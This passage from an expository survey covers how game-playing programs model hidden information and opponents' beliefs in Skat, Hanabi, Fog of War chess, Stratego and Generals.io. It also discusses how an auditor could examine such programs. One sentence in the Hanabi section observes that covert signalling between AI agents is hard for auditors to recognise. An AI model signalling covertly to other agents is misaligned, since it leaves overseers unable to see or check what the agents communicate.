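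The 2019 experiments don't show how much damage this could do, since none of the opponents was trained to exploit the method. The researchers suggest training one as future work. The older Kermit results are mildly reassuring, because Kermit beat XSkat, a program with a very different style, by about the same margin with its tables as without them. But XSkat follows fixed rules and was not trying to mislead anyone. In a chess variant with hidden kings, *InfoChess* (2026) found signs that a trained agent makes moves contrary to a belief model's predictions.

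The model's predictions can also be wrong for honest players with unusual styles, such as a very cautious bidder or an AI agent that doesn't play like a human, because the networks learn from a large pool of people. Solinas and colleagues propose adapting the model to individual opponents and smoothing the probabilities to allow for mistakes and deliberate tricks.

The final percentages don't show whether the model fits badly. If each action in the example were ten times less likely under both deals, the products would be a thousand times smaller, but the first deal would still get 92%. An observer should also check whether the actions were unlikely under every deal.

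*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses a similar comparison to defend a player against an opponent who reasons more deeply than the player can model. The player compares the opponent's behaviour with its model's predictions. If they don't match, the player concludes that the opponent falls outside the model and switches to a defensive policy. This can work even if the player never understands how it is being deceived.

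### Skat programs since 2019

Some later programs are designed to depend less on estimates of the hidden cards. The Skat player in *Knowledge-Based Paranoia Search in Trick-Taking* (2021) first looks for a card that forces a win. If it finds none, it compares the remaining possible deals, and in the endgame it chooses the best card by a vote across them.

*Transformer Based Planning in the Observation Space* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that doesn't sample deals. Its network predicts what a player will see next, such as the card an opponent will play, and the program searches through these predicted sequences. It beat the best existing Hearts program by 1.74 points a hand, but in Skat it lost to Kermit by 9.84 points a game. An auditor also has less to examine, because the program never lists likely deals.

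*Inner-Learning* (Edelkamp, 2026) instead writes the inferences as rules that people can read. Some follow from the rules of Skat, while others assume sensible play. For instance, if the soloist in a grand leads an ace from a side suit before anyone has played a jack, the program concludes that the soloist has at most one of the two black jacks. Predictions made separately for each card miss this kind of link between cards.

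Edelkamp reports that the full set of rules raised the win rate from 84.65% to 85.84% over 83,844 games of self-play. He defines the win rate as the share of games won from all three positions, but by his own counts that share was 65.6% before and 65.8% after, so it is unclear what the larger figures measure.

The program currently treats every rule as certain and never reconsiders a deal it has excluded. If a soloist with both black jacks leads the ace anyway, it excludes the true deal. Self-play is unlikely to expose this weakness, because the opponents have the same habits that the rules assume. Edelkamp leaves it to future work to replace these certainties with probabilities.

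## Hanabi: beliefs between partners who signal through their moves

In Hanabi, two to five players work as a team, and each holds their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's hand except their own. Players want their teammates to be able to interpret their moves easily, whereas poker and Skat players usually want to stop their opponents from working out their cards.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a pile. The team loses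 one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card, and the game ends when all three are gone.

Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal content. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2019) distinguishes two levels of meaning. The first, which researchers call grounded information, is true no matter who gives the hint or why, such as "this card is red". The second comes from the teammate's choice to give that hint instead of doing something else. If two partners have a convention of pointing out only playable cards, a player who is told that a card is red also knows to play it.

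### The Bayesian Action Decoder

The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) learns conventions like this through self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. Its design resembles the referee game from poker. Because an imaginary public agent knows only what everyone knows, it chooses a partial policy, which assigns an action to every set of cards the player might be looking at. The player then takes the action listed for the cards it actually sees. Both players run the same program with the same random numbers, so both know the partial policy. After seeing the action, they can rule out every set of cards for which the policy lists a different action.

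Suppose Bob holds two cards, and the public information makes the four hands below equally likely. Nobody has played a card yet, so only a 1 is playable. Alice can see Bob's hand, and it is her turn.

| Bob's older card | Bob's newer card | What the partial policy tells Alice to do |
|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | Blue 1 | Hint "red" |
| Red 3 | Blue 4 | Discard |
| Green 3 | Blue 1 | Hint "1" |
| Green 3 | Blue 4 | Discard |

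Alice hints "red", pointing to the older card. The literal meaning of the hint leaves the first two hands, each with probability 1/2. But if Bob's newer card were the blue 4, Alice would have discarded. Bob can therefore be certain that it is the blue 1 and play it, even though the hint pointed to his other card. He would also have learned from a discard that his newer card was a 4.

The update is:

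new probability of a hand ∝ old probability × (1 if the partial policy gives the observed action for that hand, otherwise 0)

This is Bayes' rule with every action probability equal to 0 or 1. These probabilities caused problems for Kermit in Skat, but they do not in BAD as long as both partners follow the same policy. They also make each action as informative as possible, since Bob would learn less if Alice sometimes acted at random. Learning requires some random experimentation, so BAD picks the partial policy at random and then follows it exactly, which keeps the actions informative.

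A real two-player game starts with 6.2 × 10^13 possible pairs of hands, too many to list. BAD therefore uses a factorised approximation, which keeps separate probabilities for each position in a player's hand:

probability of a card in a position ∝ copies not yet seen × (1 if it fits the hints, otherwise 0) × likelihood of the actions so far

To update the likelihood, BAD samples thousands of complete hands. For each card that could be in a position, it takes the sampled hands with that card there and multiplies the card's likelihood by the share of them in which the partial policy gives the observed action. In the example, half the hands with a blue 1 lead to the hint "red" and none of those with a blue 4 do, so the factors are 1/2 and 0, and the blue 1 again ends up with probability 1. BAD also reduces the count of unseen copies to allow for cards that are probably in other positions.

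As in Skat, treating cards separately can lose information about which cards occur together. Suppose Alice's partial policy had been to discard with the first and last hands in the table and to give a hint with the other two. A discard would rule out two of the four hands. But each card on its own would still have a probability of 1/2, so BAD's belief would not change.

BAD averaged 24.17 points over 100,000 two-player games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. The best hand-written program, FireFlower, averaged 23.37. In these results, a team keeps its points after losing its last life. If such games count as zero, as in most of the later experiments, BAD averaged 23.92.

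Foerster and colleagues could identify some of the conventions from the games. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner responded by playing their newest card more than 80% of the time. The researchers estimate that BAD's players got roughly 40% of their information from conventions and the rest from literal hints and counting cards.

### Replacing exact counting with a network

Later programs improved on a trained policy by searching during play. One, SPARTA, lists every hand the searching player could hold. After each of the partner's moves, it checks which of these hands would have led the partner's policy to make that move. It then tests each possible action by simulating many games to the end.

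*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a belief network, a neural network trained to predict hidden information from what a player can see. The network learns from self-play games, where the true hand is known and serves as the training target. Like the dou dizhu network, it predicts the player's own cards one at a time, from oldest to newest, so it can represent dependencies between cards that BAD's separate probabilities cannot.

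The program samples hands from this network and discards any that contradict what the player knows. It plays each candidate action forward for 16 moves, with both players following the trained policy (the blueprint), then estimates the value of the rest of the game. It departs from the blueprint only if another action looks better by more than 0.05 points. The table shows average scores over 5,000 two-player games and the average time per game for the two search methods.

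| Version | Blueprint | Exact search (SPARTA) | Learned Belief Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cards each (standard) | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 s) | 24.48 (47 s) |
| 6 cards each | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 s) | 24.76 (42 s) |
| 7 cards each, 4 hint tokens | 23.67 | ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 s) |

The network kept about 90% of exact search's improvement in the standard game and 76% with six cards, where exact search took 29 minutes a game. All the searches ran on five processor cores and one graphics card with 64 GB of memory. Training the blueprint took 40 cores and three graphics cards, and training the belief network took 20 cores and two graphics cards.

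In these tests, only one of the two players searched. The belief network was trained on games in which both players followed the blueprint, so it is inaccurate when a partner departs from the blueprint. When Hu and colleagues let both players search in the standard game, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34.

### Belief Fine-Tuning

Search creates a new policy at each decision. To interpret the resulting move, a partner needs to know what the player would have done with every other hand, which means that a belief network would need the whole policy as an input. Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, avoid this by retraining the network during the game. Once search has fixed the policy for the current decision, their method, Belief Fine-Tuning, does the following:

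1. Sample possible situations from the current belief network.
2. In each one, let the player act according to the policy that search has just produced.
3. Record what everyone would see, such as a hint or a discard, together with the hidden cards.
4. Train the network on these examples to predict the cards from what everyone sees.

For Alice and Bob, the examples would always pair the hint "red" with the red 3 and blue 1, and never with the blue 4. The network would learn the meaning of the hint from the data without receiving the policy. But the samples come from the network's own previous belief, so an error there carries over into the new training data.

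With both players searching, the average scores were:

| Version | Blueprint | Network without fine-tuning | Belief Fine-Tuning | Exact beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cards, 8 hint tokens | 24.23 | 24.35 | 24.58 | 24.62 |
| 5 cards, 2 hint tokens | 22.99 | 23.35 | 23.69 | 23.76 |
| 7 cards, 4 hint tokens | 23.67 | 23.71 | 24.18 | too large to compute |

Fine-tuning came close to exact beliefs where a comparison was possible. Without it, the search also consistently overestimated its improvement over the blueprint, because a plan can look good when the belief behind it is wrong. The benefit of having both players search is less clear in the largest version, where one searching player with Belief Fine-Tuning also scored 24.18 and Learned Belief Search had already reached 24.26.

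The method requires a lot of computation, since it takes 10,000 training steps at every decision. Sokota and colleagues note that this may be too slow for programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL, which need to evaluate many public belief states within one search. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* has since reported higher scores, with new records for every team size from two to five.

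### Partners with different conventions

All of these programs played with partners that shared their training. Suppose Bob plays with a different Alice, who hints "red" simply to identify red cards. After her hint, his newer card is equally likely to be the blue 1 or the blue 4. Bob applies Bayes' rule correctly but still uses his model of the first Alice, so he is certain that the card is the blue 1. He plays it, and the team loses a life half the time.

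In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tested 12 agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a successor to BAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but 2.52 with agents from other training runs of the same method, because the agents in each run had learned their own arbitrary code.

An auditor who doesn't know the code has a similar problem. When Bob plays a card that no hint has pointed to, he might be guessing, following a convention or peeking at his hand. The auditor can't tell which from the literal hints alone, and covert signalling between AI agents is hard to recognise for the same reason.

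### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning prevents agents from inventing arbitrary codes. The agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy, π₀, had produced them, whoever actually made them. It plans its own moves on the assumption that everyone will follow a new policy, π₁, from now on. The value of an action a is:

Q(a) = average of (immediate reward + value of continuing with π₁)

The average is over the possible hidden situations, weighted by the belief that π₀ would imply. The new policy then chooses actions with probabilities

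π₁(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/T)

where a small value of T makes the agent choose the best action almost every time.

The simplest choice for π₀ is a player who acts at random. A random player's choices don't depend on the cards, so the action probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule and only grounded information remains. After the hint "red", Bob would give the blue 1 and the blue 4 a probability of 1/2 each. To get him to play the blue 1, Alice would have to give him a factual hint about it, such as that it is a 1.

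A small game shows how this differs from other kinds of training. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing any points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and gain half a point.

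In self-play, agents learn to use the light bulb, but some runs use "on" for cat and others for dog. Partners from different runs score +10 or −10, each about half the time. An agent trained to play with a random partner ends the game, since it expects Bob to guess randomly. The off-belief learner expects Bob to ignore any code and act on what he sees, so it removes the barrier and scores 5 with a partner from any run.

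Hu and colleagues prove that, in games of limited length where players take turns, a given π₀ and T lead to exactly one π₁, so in theory separately trained agents will behave the same way. The method can also be repeated, with the π₁ from one level serving as π₀ for the next. A level-2 agent assumes that hints come from a partner who shares useful facts, so it can infer from a hint that a card is probably worth playing. Conventions return at these higher levels, but they follow from the level below instead of from accidents in training.

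The researchers trained a belief network on Hanabi games played by π₀. At each training step, they sampled a new hand from this network and simulated how the game would continue if the player held it. They then tested the agents with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot signals mostly with numbers and Color Bot with colours, while Clone Bot imitates people from an online gaming site. The table gives average scores in two-player games.

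| Method | Copy of itself | Another training run | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play is an earlier method that stops agents from giving arbitrary meanings to interchangeable features, such as the five colours. Its high score with Rank Bot is misleading because Rank Bot is one of the Other-Play agents.

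At level 1, a team can average almost 21 points without any conventions. Further levels improved the results with Color Bot and Clone Bot, but the score with Rank Bot peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and then fell. Repeated reasoning about a sensible partner doesn't always lead to the conventions a particular partner uses.

Clone Bot is only a weak stand-in for human players. In three-player games, it averaged 17.46 points with copies of itself and 14.09 with the best off-belief learner. An agent trained with off-belief learning also keeps the same policy throughout a game, whereas people often adapt to a new partner as they play. The level-1 belief is a useful starting point for an auditor because it requires no knowledge of the players' habits, but it understates what a player can know when the partners share a convention.

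### Human stand-ins and language models

Tests with real people are costly and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained programs on a large collection of human games to stand in for people. Other researchers can test their own programs with these stand-ins in two- and three-player games, but only through a controlled system. They released only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that learn from little data.

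Language models play Hanabi without being trained in a particular partner's signalling conventions. The *LLM-Hanabi* benchmark (2025) tests how well they infer the reasons behind a partner's moves. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, in which 17 models played 40 games each, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and over 23 for the best specialised programs. The models tested, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini, are no longer the strongest available.

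The models scored below even the 20.92 points that level-1 off-belief learners reached in two-player games without conventions. The true gap may be larger, because Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing their last life.

In one condition, the prompt listed the colours and numbers that each card could still have, given the hints. It also included strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities. Compared with a minimal prompt, this raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by an average of 2.7 points, but lowered those of the GPT-4.1 models by 2.4. Since the prompt added several things at once, the lists may not explain the gains. In a small test on a single deal, Grok-3-mini did slightly better when the researchers removed similar lists from another benchmark's prompt.

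In another condition, the models had to keep their own notes on what each teammate knew about their cards. Scores averaged 2.7 points lower than with the prompt that supplied the lists. The drop was 1.2 for o3 and about 3.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. These notes are elicited second-order beliefs. Two players can write down different things about the same teammate, which can't happen in BAD because both players calculate the same public belief.

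Training can close part of the gap. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ratings of possible moves from o3's games. With the fuller prompt, its average score rose 7.5 points, to within about three points of o4-mini's.

Language models from different families also seem to cooperate without the collapse seen with the Simplified Action Decoder. In the note-keeping condition, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok-3-mini player and the rest o4-mini scored in between. This is only one pair of models, and the result may partly reflect their weak play, since players who gain little from conventions lose less when a partner doesn't share them.

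## Fog of War chess and Stratego: too many hidden positions to list

Fog of War chess and Stratego have far too many possible hidden positions for a program to store them all, as it can with the roughly 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player hold'em. Two recent programs have still beaten the leading human players. Obscuro reasons about a small sample of the possible chess positions, and Ataraxos uses a belief network to generate likely arrangements of its opponent's Stratego pieces.

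In Fog of War chess, players see their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. If something blocks a pawn, the player knows that the square is occupied but not by what. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a 10-by-10 board. The opponent can see where the pieces stand, but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn the two ranks and at least one piece leaves the board. A player usually wins by capturing the enemy Flag, which can't move.

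| Game | What one player might be facing | Common-knowledge set |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player hold'em | 1,225 hands | up to 1.6 million pairs of hands |
| Fog of War chess | usually thousands to millions of positions, at worst over 10^9 | at worst over 10^18 positions |
| Stratego | over 10^33 arrangements at the start | over 10^66 pairs of arrangements at the start |

The last Stratego figure is the square of 10^33, since either player could have chosen any arrangement.

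### Common-knowledge sets

Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, define the common-knowledge set as the smallest set of histories that is commonly known to contain the true one. A history is the full sequence of moves so far. We can build the set by starting with the true history, adding every history that either player can't tell apart from it, and repeating this for each added history until no new ones appear.

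In three-card poker, this links all six possible deals in a ring. With the first player's card written first, the order is K–Q, K–J, Q–J, Q–K, J–K, J–Q and back to K–Q. Neighbouring deals give one player the same card, so that player can't tell them apart.

The number of steps between two deals measures the order of knowledge that separates them. Suppose the true deal is K–Q, which is three steps from Q–K. The first player thinks the deal might be K–J. If it were, the second player would think it might be Q–J, and if it were Q–J, the first player would think it might be Q–K. So everyone knows that everyone knows the deal isn't Q–K, but adding a third "everyone knows" makes the statement false.

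Chains in Fog of War chess can be much longer. Zhang and Sandholm found by computer search that nine levels of "I think that you think" connect the position after 1. Nc3 g5 2. Nh3 d5 to the position after 1. Nf3 e5 2. h3 Qh4, even though a player in the first would have no reason to think about the second. After two moves each, the longest such chain between any two positions has ten steps.

The search methods from poker would need to find this connection before they could analyse either position. They use public belief states, and almost no information is public in Fog of War chess, so the set of positions to consider becomes enormous. Chess also lacks poker's shortcuts, which make the amount of computation depend on the number of hands one player might hold instead of the number of pairs of hands.

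To show how large the common-knowledge set can get, Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which all eight white pawns stand face to face with the black pawns. Behind the pawns, each player can arrange the other eight pieces on 24 squares in about 2 × 10^9 ways, with one bishop on light squares and one on dark. Players know their own arrangement, so each faces about 2 × 10^9 possible positions. The common-knowledge set allows any white arrangement with any black one, so it contains about 4 × 10^18 positions.

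Such games almost never happen, because players try to find out where the enemy pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games, Obscuro had an average of 17,264 possible positions to consider. The number can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back to hundreds within a few moves.

A program might try to avoid listing the whole set by checking directly whether two histories belong to it, but there may be no quick way to do this. As Zhang and Sandholm note, Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues showed in *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) that this problem and others like it are intractable in the worst case. The result makes a shortcut for Fog of War chess unlikely but doesn't rule one out, because it concerns games in general.

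### How Obscuro searches

Obscuro never computes the common-knowledge set. On each turn, it does the following:

1. It updates a complete list of the positions that are consistent with everything it has seen. This list is its information set, and it usually has fewer than a million entries.
2. It takes the game tree from its previous search and adds random positions from the list until the tree contains at least 256 of them, or all of them if there are fewer.
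3. It removes every position that the opponent, as far as Obscuro knows, could not consider possible.
4. It solves the remaining game with a form of counterfactual regret minimization, the method that ReBeL uses. At the same time, it extends the tree along the lines of play that look relevant. Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, evaluates the new positions as if both players could see the whole board.
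5. When time runs out, it picks at random from at most three of the best moves, using the probabilities it has calculated. If the calculated strategy doesn't look safe, it simply plays the most probable move.

Step 3 keeps the positions that Obscuro considers possible and any that the opponent couldn't tell apart from one of those. Suppose a program with this rule plays three-card poker in the first seat and holds K. It keeps K–Q and K–J, the two deals it considers possible. It also keeps J–Q, which an opponent with Q would consider possible, and Q–J, which an opponent with J would consider possible. It drops J–K and Q–K because the opponent can't hold the king.

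Obscuro can bluff because it keeps track of the positions its opponent considers possible. Some earlier programs for hidden-information chess pessimistically assumed that the opponent could see everything, which makes bluffing useless. In one game against itself, Obscuro, playing White, captured a piece on d6 with a bishop even though it knew that Black could recapture. Black didn't know where the white queen was. If the white queen had been on d1, behind the bishop, Black could have lost its own queen by recapturing.

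Obscuro makes the pessimistic assumption for positions it has just sampled from its list, because it has no earlier calculation of what the opponent might think in them.

### What the shortcut gives up

The deals that the program dropped in three-card poker can still affect the right strategy. Compared with checking, a bluff with J gains two chips if the opponent folds and loses one if the opponent calls, so it breaks even when the opponent folds a third of the time. In the full game, an opponent facing a J holds K half the time and never folds it, so they must fold Q two thirds of the time and call with it one third. In the reduced game, an opponent facing a J always holds Q, so they need to fold it only a third of the time and call with it two thirds.

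The program holding K would therefore expect a player with Q to call twice as often as a good opponent would. Its list of possible deals is correct, but it mispredicts how the opponent will play because it ignores what a player with J would fear. Obscuro's procedure is more elaborate and uses fixed payments like those in the poker programs, but the same kind of error can occur.

Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their method has no guarantee of safety. They had already found a game in which searching with an earlier version makes the strategy worse than leaving it alone. They defend the method partly on the practical grounds that the guarantees in poker compare the result with a complete blueprint strategy, which Obscuro doesn't have. Obscuro starts from what it calculated on the previous move, which is often poor deep in the tree, so there is usually more to gain than lose from changing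 it. Other researchers have developed a safe version, but it has to stay close to the starting strategy, and Zhang and Sandholm argue that it would miss long-term bluffs.

### Obscuro's results

| Opponent | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

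The games against people were fast, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Zhang and Sandholm left 17 games out of the second row, for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Twenty games against the top player are enough to show that Obscuro was stronger (p = 0.012), but too few to show how much stronger.

Obscuro doesn't need much hardware. It played its matches against humans on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. In tests at five seconds a move, its search trees contained about a million positions on average.

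Estimating which situations are likely gives Obscuro a small but real advantage. When it solves the game, it divides half of the weight equally among all the situations the opponent might be in and bases the other half on the opponent's strategy from the previous search. The full program scored 53.3% over 10,000 games against a version that gave all situations equal weight. By comparison, it scored 70.2% against a version that chose its moves with fewer limits on randomness.

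Like the poker programs, Obscuro does not learn how a particular opponent plays. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that it could improve by using an opponent model to choose which positions to sample, as the Skat programs do with deals.

For an auditor, the complete list of positions is Obscuro's most useful output. It shows exactly which positions Obscuro could not rule out and doesn't depend on assumptions about the opponent. But it doesn't show how likely each position was, which can determine whether a move was reasonable.

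Obscuro occasionally loses in two moves. White advances the c-pawn and Black the d-pawn, which opens a diagonal to Black's king. White's queen moves to a4 and attacks the king, but Black can't see the attack, plays something else and loses the king. In 10,000 games against itself, Obscuro lost ten within six moves, all to this kind of attack. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games were probably consistent with optimal play, because always guarding against a rare attack would also have drawbacks. An auditor who sees the whole board might still call all ten losses blunders.

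### Ataraxos

Obscuro's method requires storing the full list of possible positions. No computer could store that list for Stratego, which has over 10^33 possible arrangements at the start of a game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* presents Ataraxos, which replaces the list with a belief network.

Ataraxos first learns to arrange and move its pieces by playing against itself. The researchers then train the belief network on games between copies of the finished player, using the true ranks of the pieces as the right answers, as in Hanabi.

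The network's input is the board as one player sees it, the last 32 moves, and a record of how each piece has behaved, including which others it has threatened, run away from, protected, or could have attacked but didn't. These actions are evidence of the piece's rank. For instance, an unknown piece that retreats from a Major is less likely to outrank it.

The network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, row by row. Each prediction depends on the earlier ones, as in the networks for Hanabi and dou dizhu, so once the network has placed the opponent's only Marshal, it won't place another. This produces a complete arrangement, and repeating the process samples arrangements in proportion to the probability the network assigns them.

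Before each move, Ataraxos uses these samples to search:

1. It generates about 1,000 ÷ (number of legal moves) arrangements. With 40 legal moves, that makes 25.
2. It tries every legal move against every arrangement and plays each game on for a total of 40 moves. Its move network chooses the moves for both sides.
3. It estimates the chances of winning from the positions it reaches, and averages them for each legal move. The result is a value q between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
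4. It adjusts the probabilities from its move network and picks a move at random from the new ones.

The adjustment follows this formula:

new probability of a move ∝ (e^q × r^0.002 × p^0.02)^(1/0.022)

Here p is the probability that the move network assigns to the move, and r is the probability that a random player would choose it. If two moves have the same p and r, but one has a value 0.05 higher, that move becomes about ten times as likely.

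The researchers tested several versions and rated them on the Elo scale, where a lead of 70 points corresponds to scoring about 60%.

| Version | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search with the belief network | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search with the belief network, but without p in the formula | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

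Search with the belief network was clearly better than no search. It scored 70 Elo points higher than search with random-play beliefs, but the two intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers warn that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego, where the randomness of good play can shrink the margin between two players.

The last row shows the danger of relying too heavily on the simulated games, in which the opponent always plays like Ataraxos. Without p to keep the new policy near the old one, the search exploits quirks in its own move network that other opponents don't share.

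### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win.

Niemeijer had opportunities to find a weakness in Ataraxos. The match lasted three weeks, and the researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play and paid him for each win and draw. Because he could change his approach from game to game, the games were not independent, and the usual statistical tests apply only roughly. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

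In Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with eight pieces per player, Niemeijer played 50 games against Ataraxos without search and then 50 with it. He lost the first series 21 to 26, with 3 draws, and the second 14 to 31, with 5 draws. The margin widened even though he already knew how the program tended to set up its pieces, which suggests that search helps against people too.

The researchers estimate that training the main Stratego networks would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Training the players took a week on 16 graphics processors, and training the belief network took four days on four processors. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, did not reach the level of the top players. The researchers estimate that training it cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on what one of its developers remembered.

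### Whose habits the belief network has learned

Ataraxos plays differently from Niemeijer. Players who studied its games say it puts its Flag in a back corner more often than people do and arranges its pieces less predictably. It uses some bluffs less often than people do, and it uses others that people consider far too risky.

The researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to prepare Ataraxos for unfamiliar opponents. Dropout discourages the network from relying on a few narrow patterns, so its predictions should be more accurate in positions that rarely arise in self-play. But it doesn't teach the network anything about human habits, because all the training data comes from games between copies of Ataraxos.

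The network therefore estimates which pieces Ataraxos would probably have if it had made the opponent's moves. Suppose an unknown piece, equally likely to be strong or weak, starts chasing a valuable one. A strong piece would always chase, and in self-play a weak piece chases half the time as a bluff. By Bayes' rule, the chasing piece is strong with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2), or 67%. If the opponent is a person who would bluff with a weak piece only one time in ten, the correct probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/10), or 91%.

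Ataraxos can still play well despite this error. Its search estimates what each move is worth when both sides follow the policy it learned in self-play, then makes one more small improvement to that policy. The aim is a policy that nobody can exploit. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a policy does at least as well on average against a person with unusual habits as against a perfect opponent. Stratego is too large to check directly how close Ataraxos comes to such a policy, so the evidence is its match record.

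The 67% figure is the wrong answer for an auditor who wants to know whether a human player was bluffing, or what an opponent who knew that player should have thought. Ataraxos's strong play is not evidence that its belief network describes other players correctly.

The network would be better at predicting Ataraxos's own hidden pieces, since it was built to predict that player. Its estimates would still be slightly off, because Ataraxos searches before it moves in matches but didn't in the training games. Niemeijer had no such network, so it would be unfair to judge his decisions by its estimates.

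### Beliefs without probabilities

A simpler kind of belief state records only what is possible. *Modeling Uncertainty* (Morenville and Piette, 2025) gives each hidden piece a list of identities it could still have, and combines the lists with the known number of pieces of each kind. When a player's action rules out an identity, the program removes it from the list and checks what else it can rule out.

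Suppose a player has five hidden pieces: a Flag, a Bomb, a Miner and two Soldiers. Flags and Bombs can't move. If three pieces have moved, the rules alone imply that they are the Miner and the two Soldiers, and that the other two are the Flag and the Bomb.

The same approach can produce rough probabilities. Each of the three pieces that moved is the Miner in one out of three possible arrangements. Morenville and Piette use belief propagation to estimate these probabilities without listing every arrangement. The simpler version chooses randomly among the identities still allowed, so it would label the first piece it fills in as the Miner half the time.

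They compared beliefs with and without probabilities in a small form of Stratego, with five pieces a side on a 5-by-5 board, and in Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards each. Two search programs each used both kinds of belief. In each 1,000-game comparison, the version with probabilities won between 50.1% and 50.9% against the one without. With that many games, chance could produce a difference of about three percentage points. Changing the search program mattered much more. In Goofspiel, the better program won 78.5% of its games against the other when both used beliefs without probabilities.

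Neither version uses information about how the opponent plays. The probabilities come from counting arrangements, so a piece that retreats from a Major gets the same probabilities as one that moves for no reason. The experiment therefore shows that precise counting made little difference in two small games, but it didn't test how much a program could learn from behaviour. In Skat, where players' bids reveal a lot about their cards, the older Kermit tables improved play substantially, and later models did better still. Morenville and Piette expect probabilities to matter more in games where uncertainty lasts longer or where programs use beliefs more directly.

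An auditor can catch some mistakes, such as treating a piece as a Bomb after it has moved, with just a list of possibilities and without a player model.

### Superhuman play without a separate belief model

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) goes further, with an agent that uses neither search nor a separate belief model. In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players build up armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to those, but a public scoreboard shows each player's total land and troops.

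The agent learned by playing against its current self for seven days on four graphics processors. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. The learning method, a policy gradient, made actions more likely when they led to better results than expected. A single network processes the game and chooses a move.

That network does receive records of what the player has observed, including which cells the player has seen, where enemy troops last appeared and how long ago, and the past 512 values of the opponent's land and troop totals. It receives no estimate of where the enemy general is until someone has found it.

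Over two months on the public ranking for two-player games, the agent came first in all ten weekly tables and won 946 of 1,147 games. It also beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It lost none of its 13 games against Human.exe, a program with hand-written rules that does keep an explicit belief state. Human.exe tracks armies that have disappeared from view and works out where the enemy general might be from scoreboard changes and where armies reappear.

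A program can therefore play at a superhuman level without calculating a belief state as a separate step. Training can build the same information into the policy. Over millions of games, similar observations occur with the enemy general in different places, and the agent learns which move works best on average. Common locations influence that average more than rare ones, as in a calculation with explicit probabilities. But these frequencies come from self-play, so the agent has the same limitation as Ataraxos in inferring what a particular person was doing.

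Straka and colleagues found something in the network that resembles a belief. Attention heads determine which parts of the input the network combines, and one of this network's 56 heads often focused on the area where the enemy general was hidden. The researchers divided the map into 64 patches and checked this head in 2,048 self-play games.

| Stage of the game | Strongest attention on the right patch | On the right patch or next to it |
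|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% of turns | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General found | 94% | 99% |

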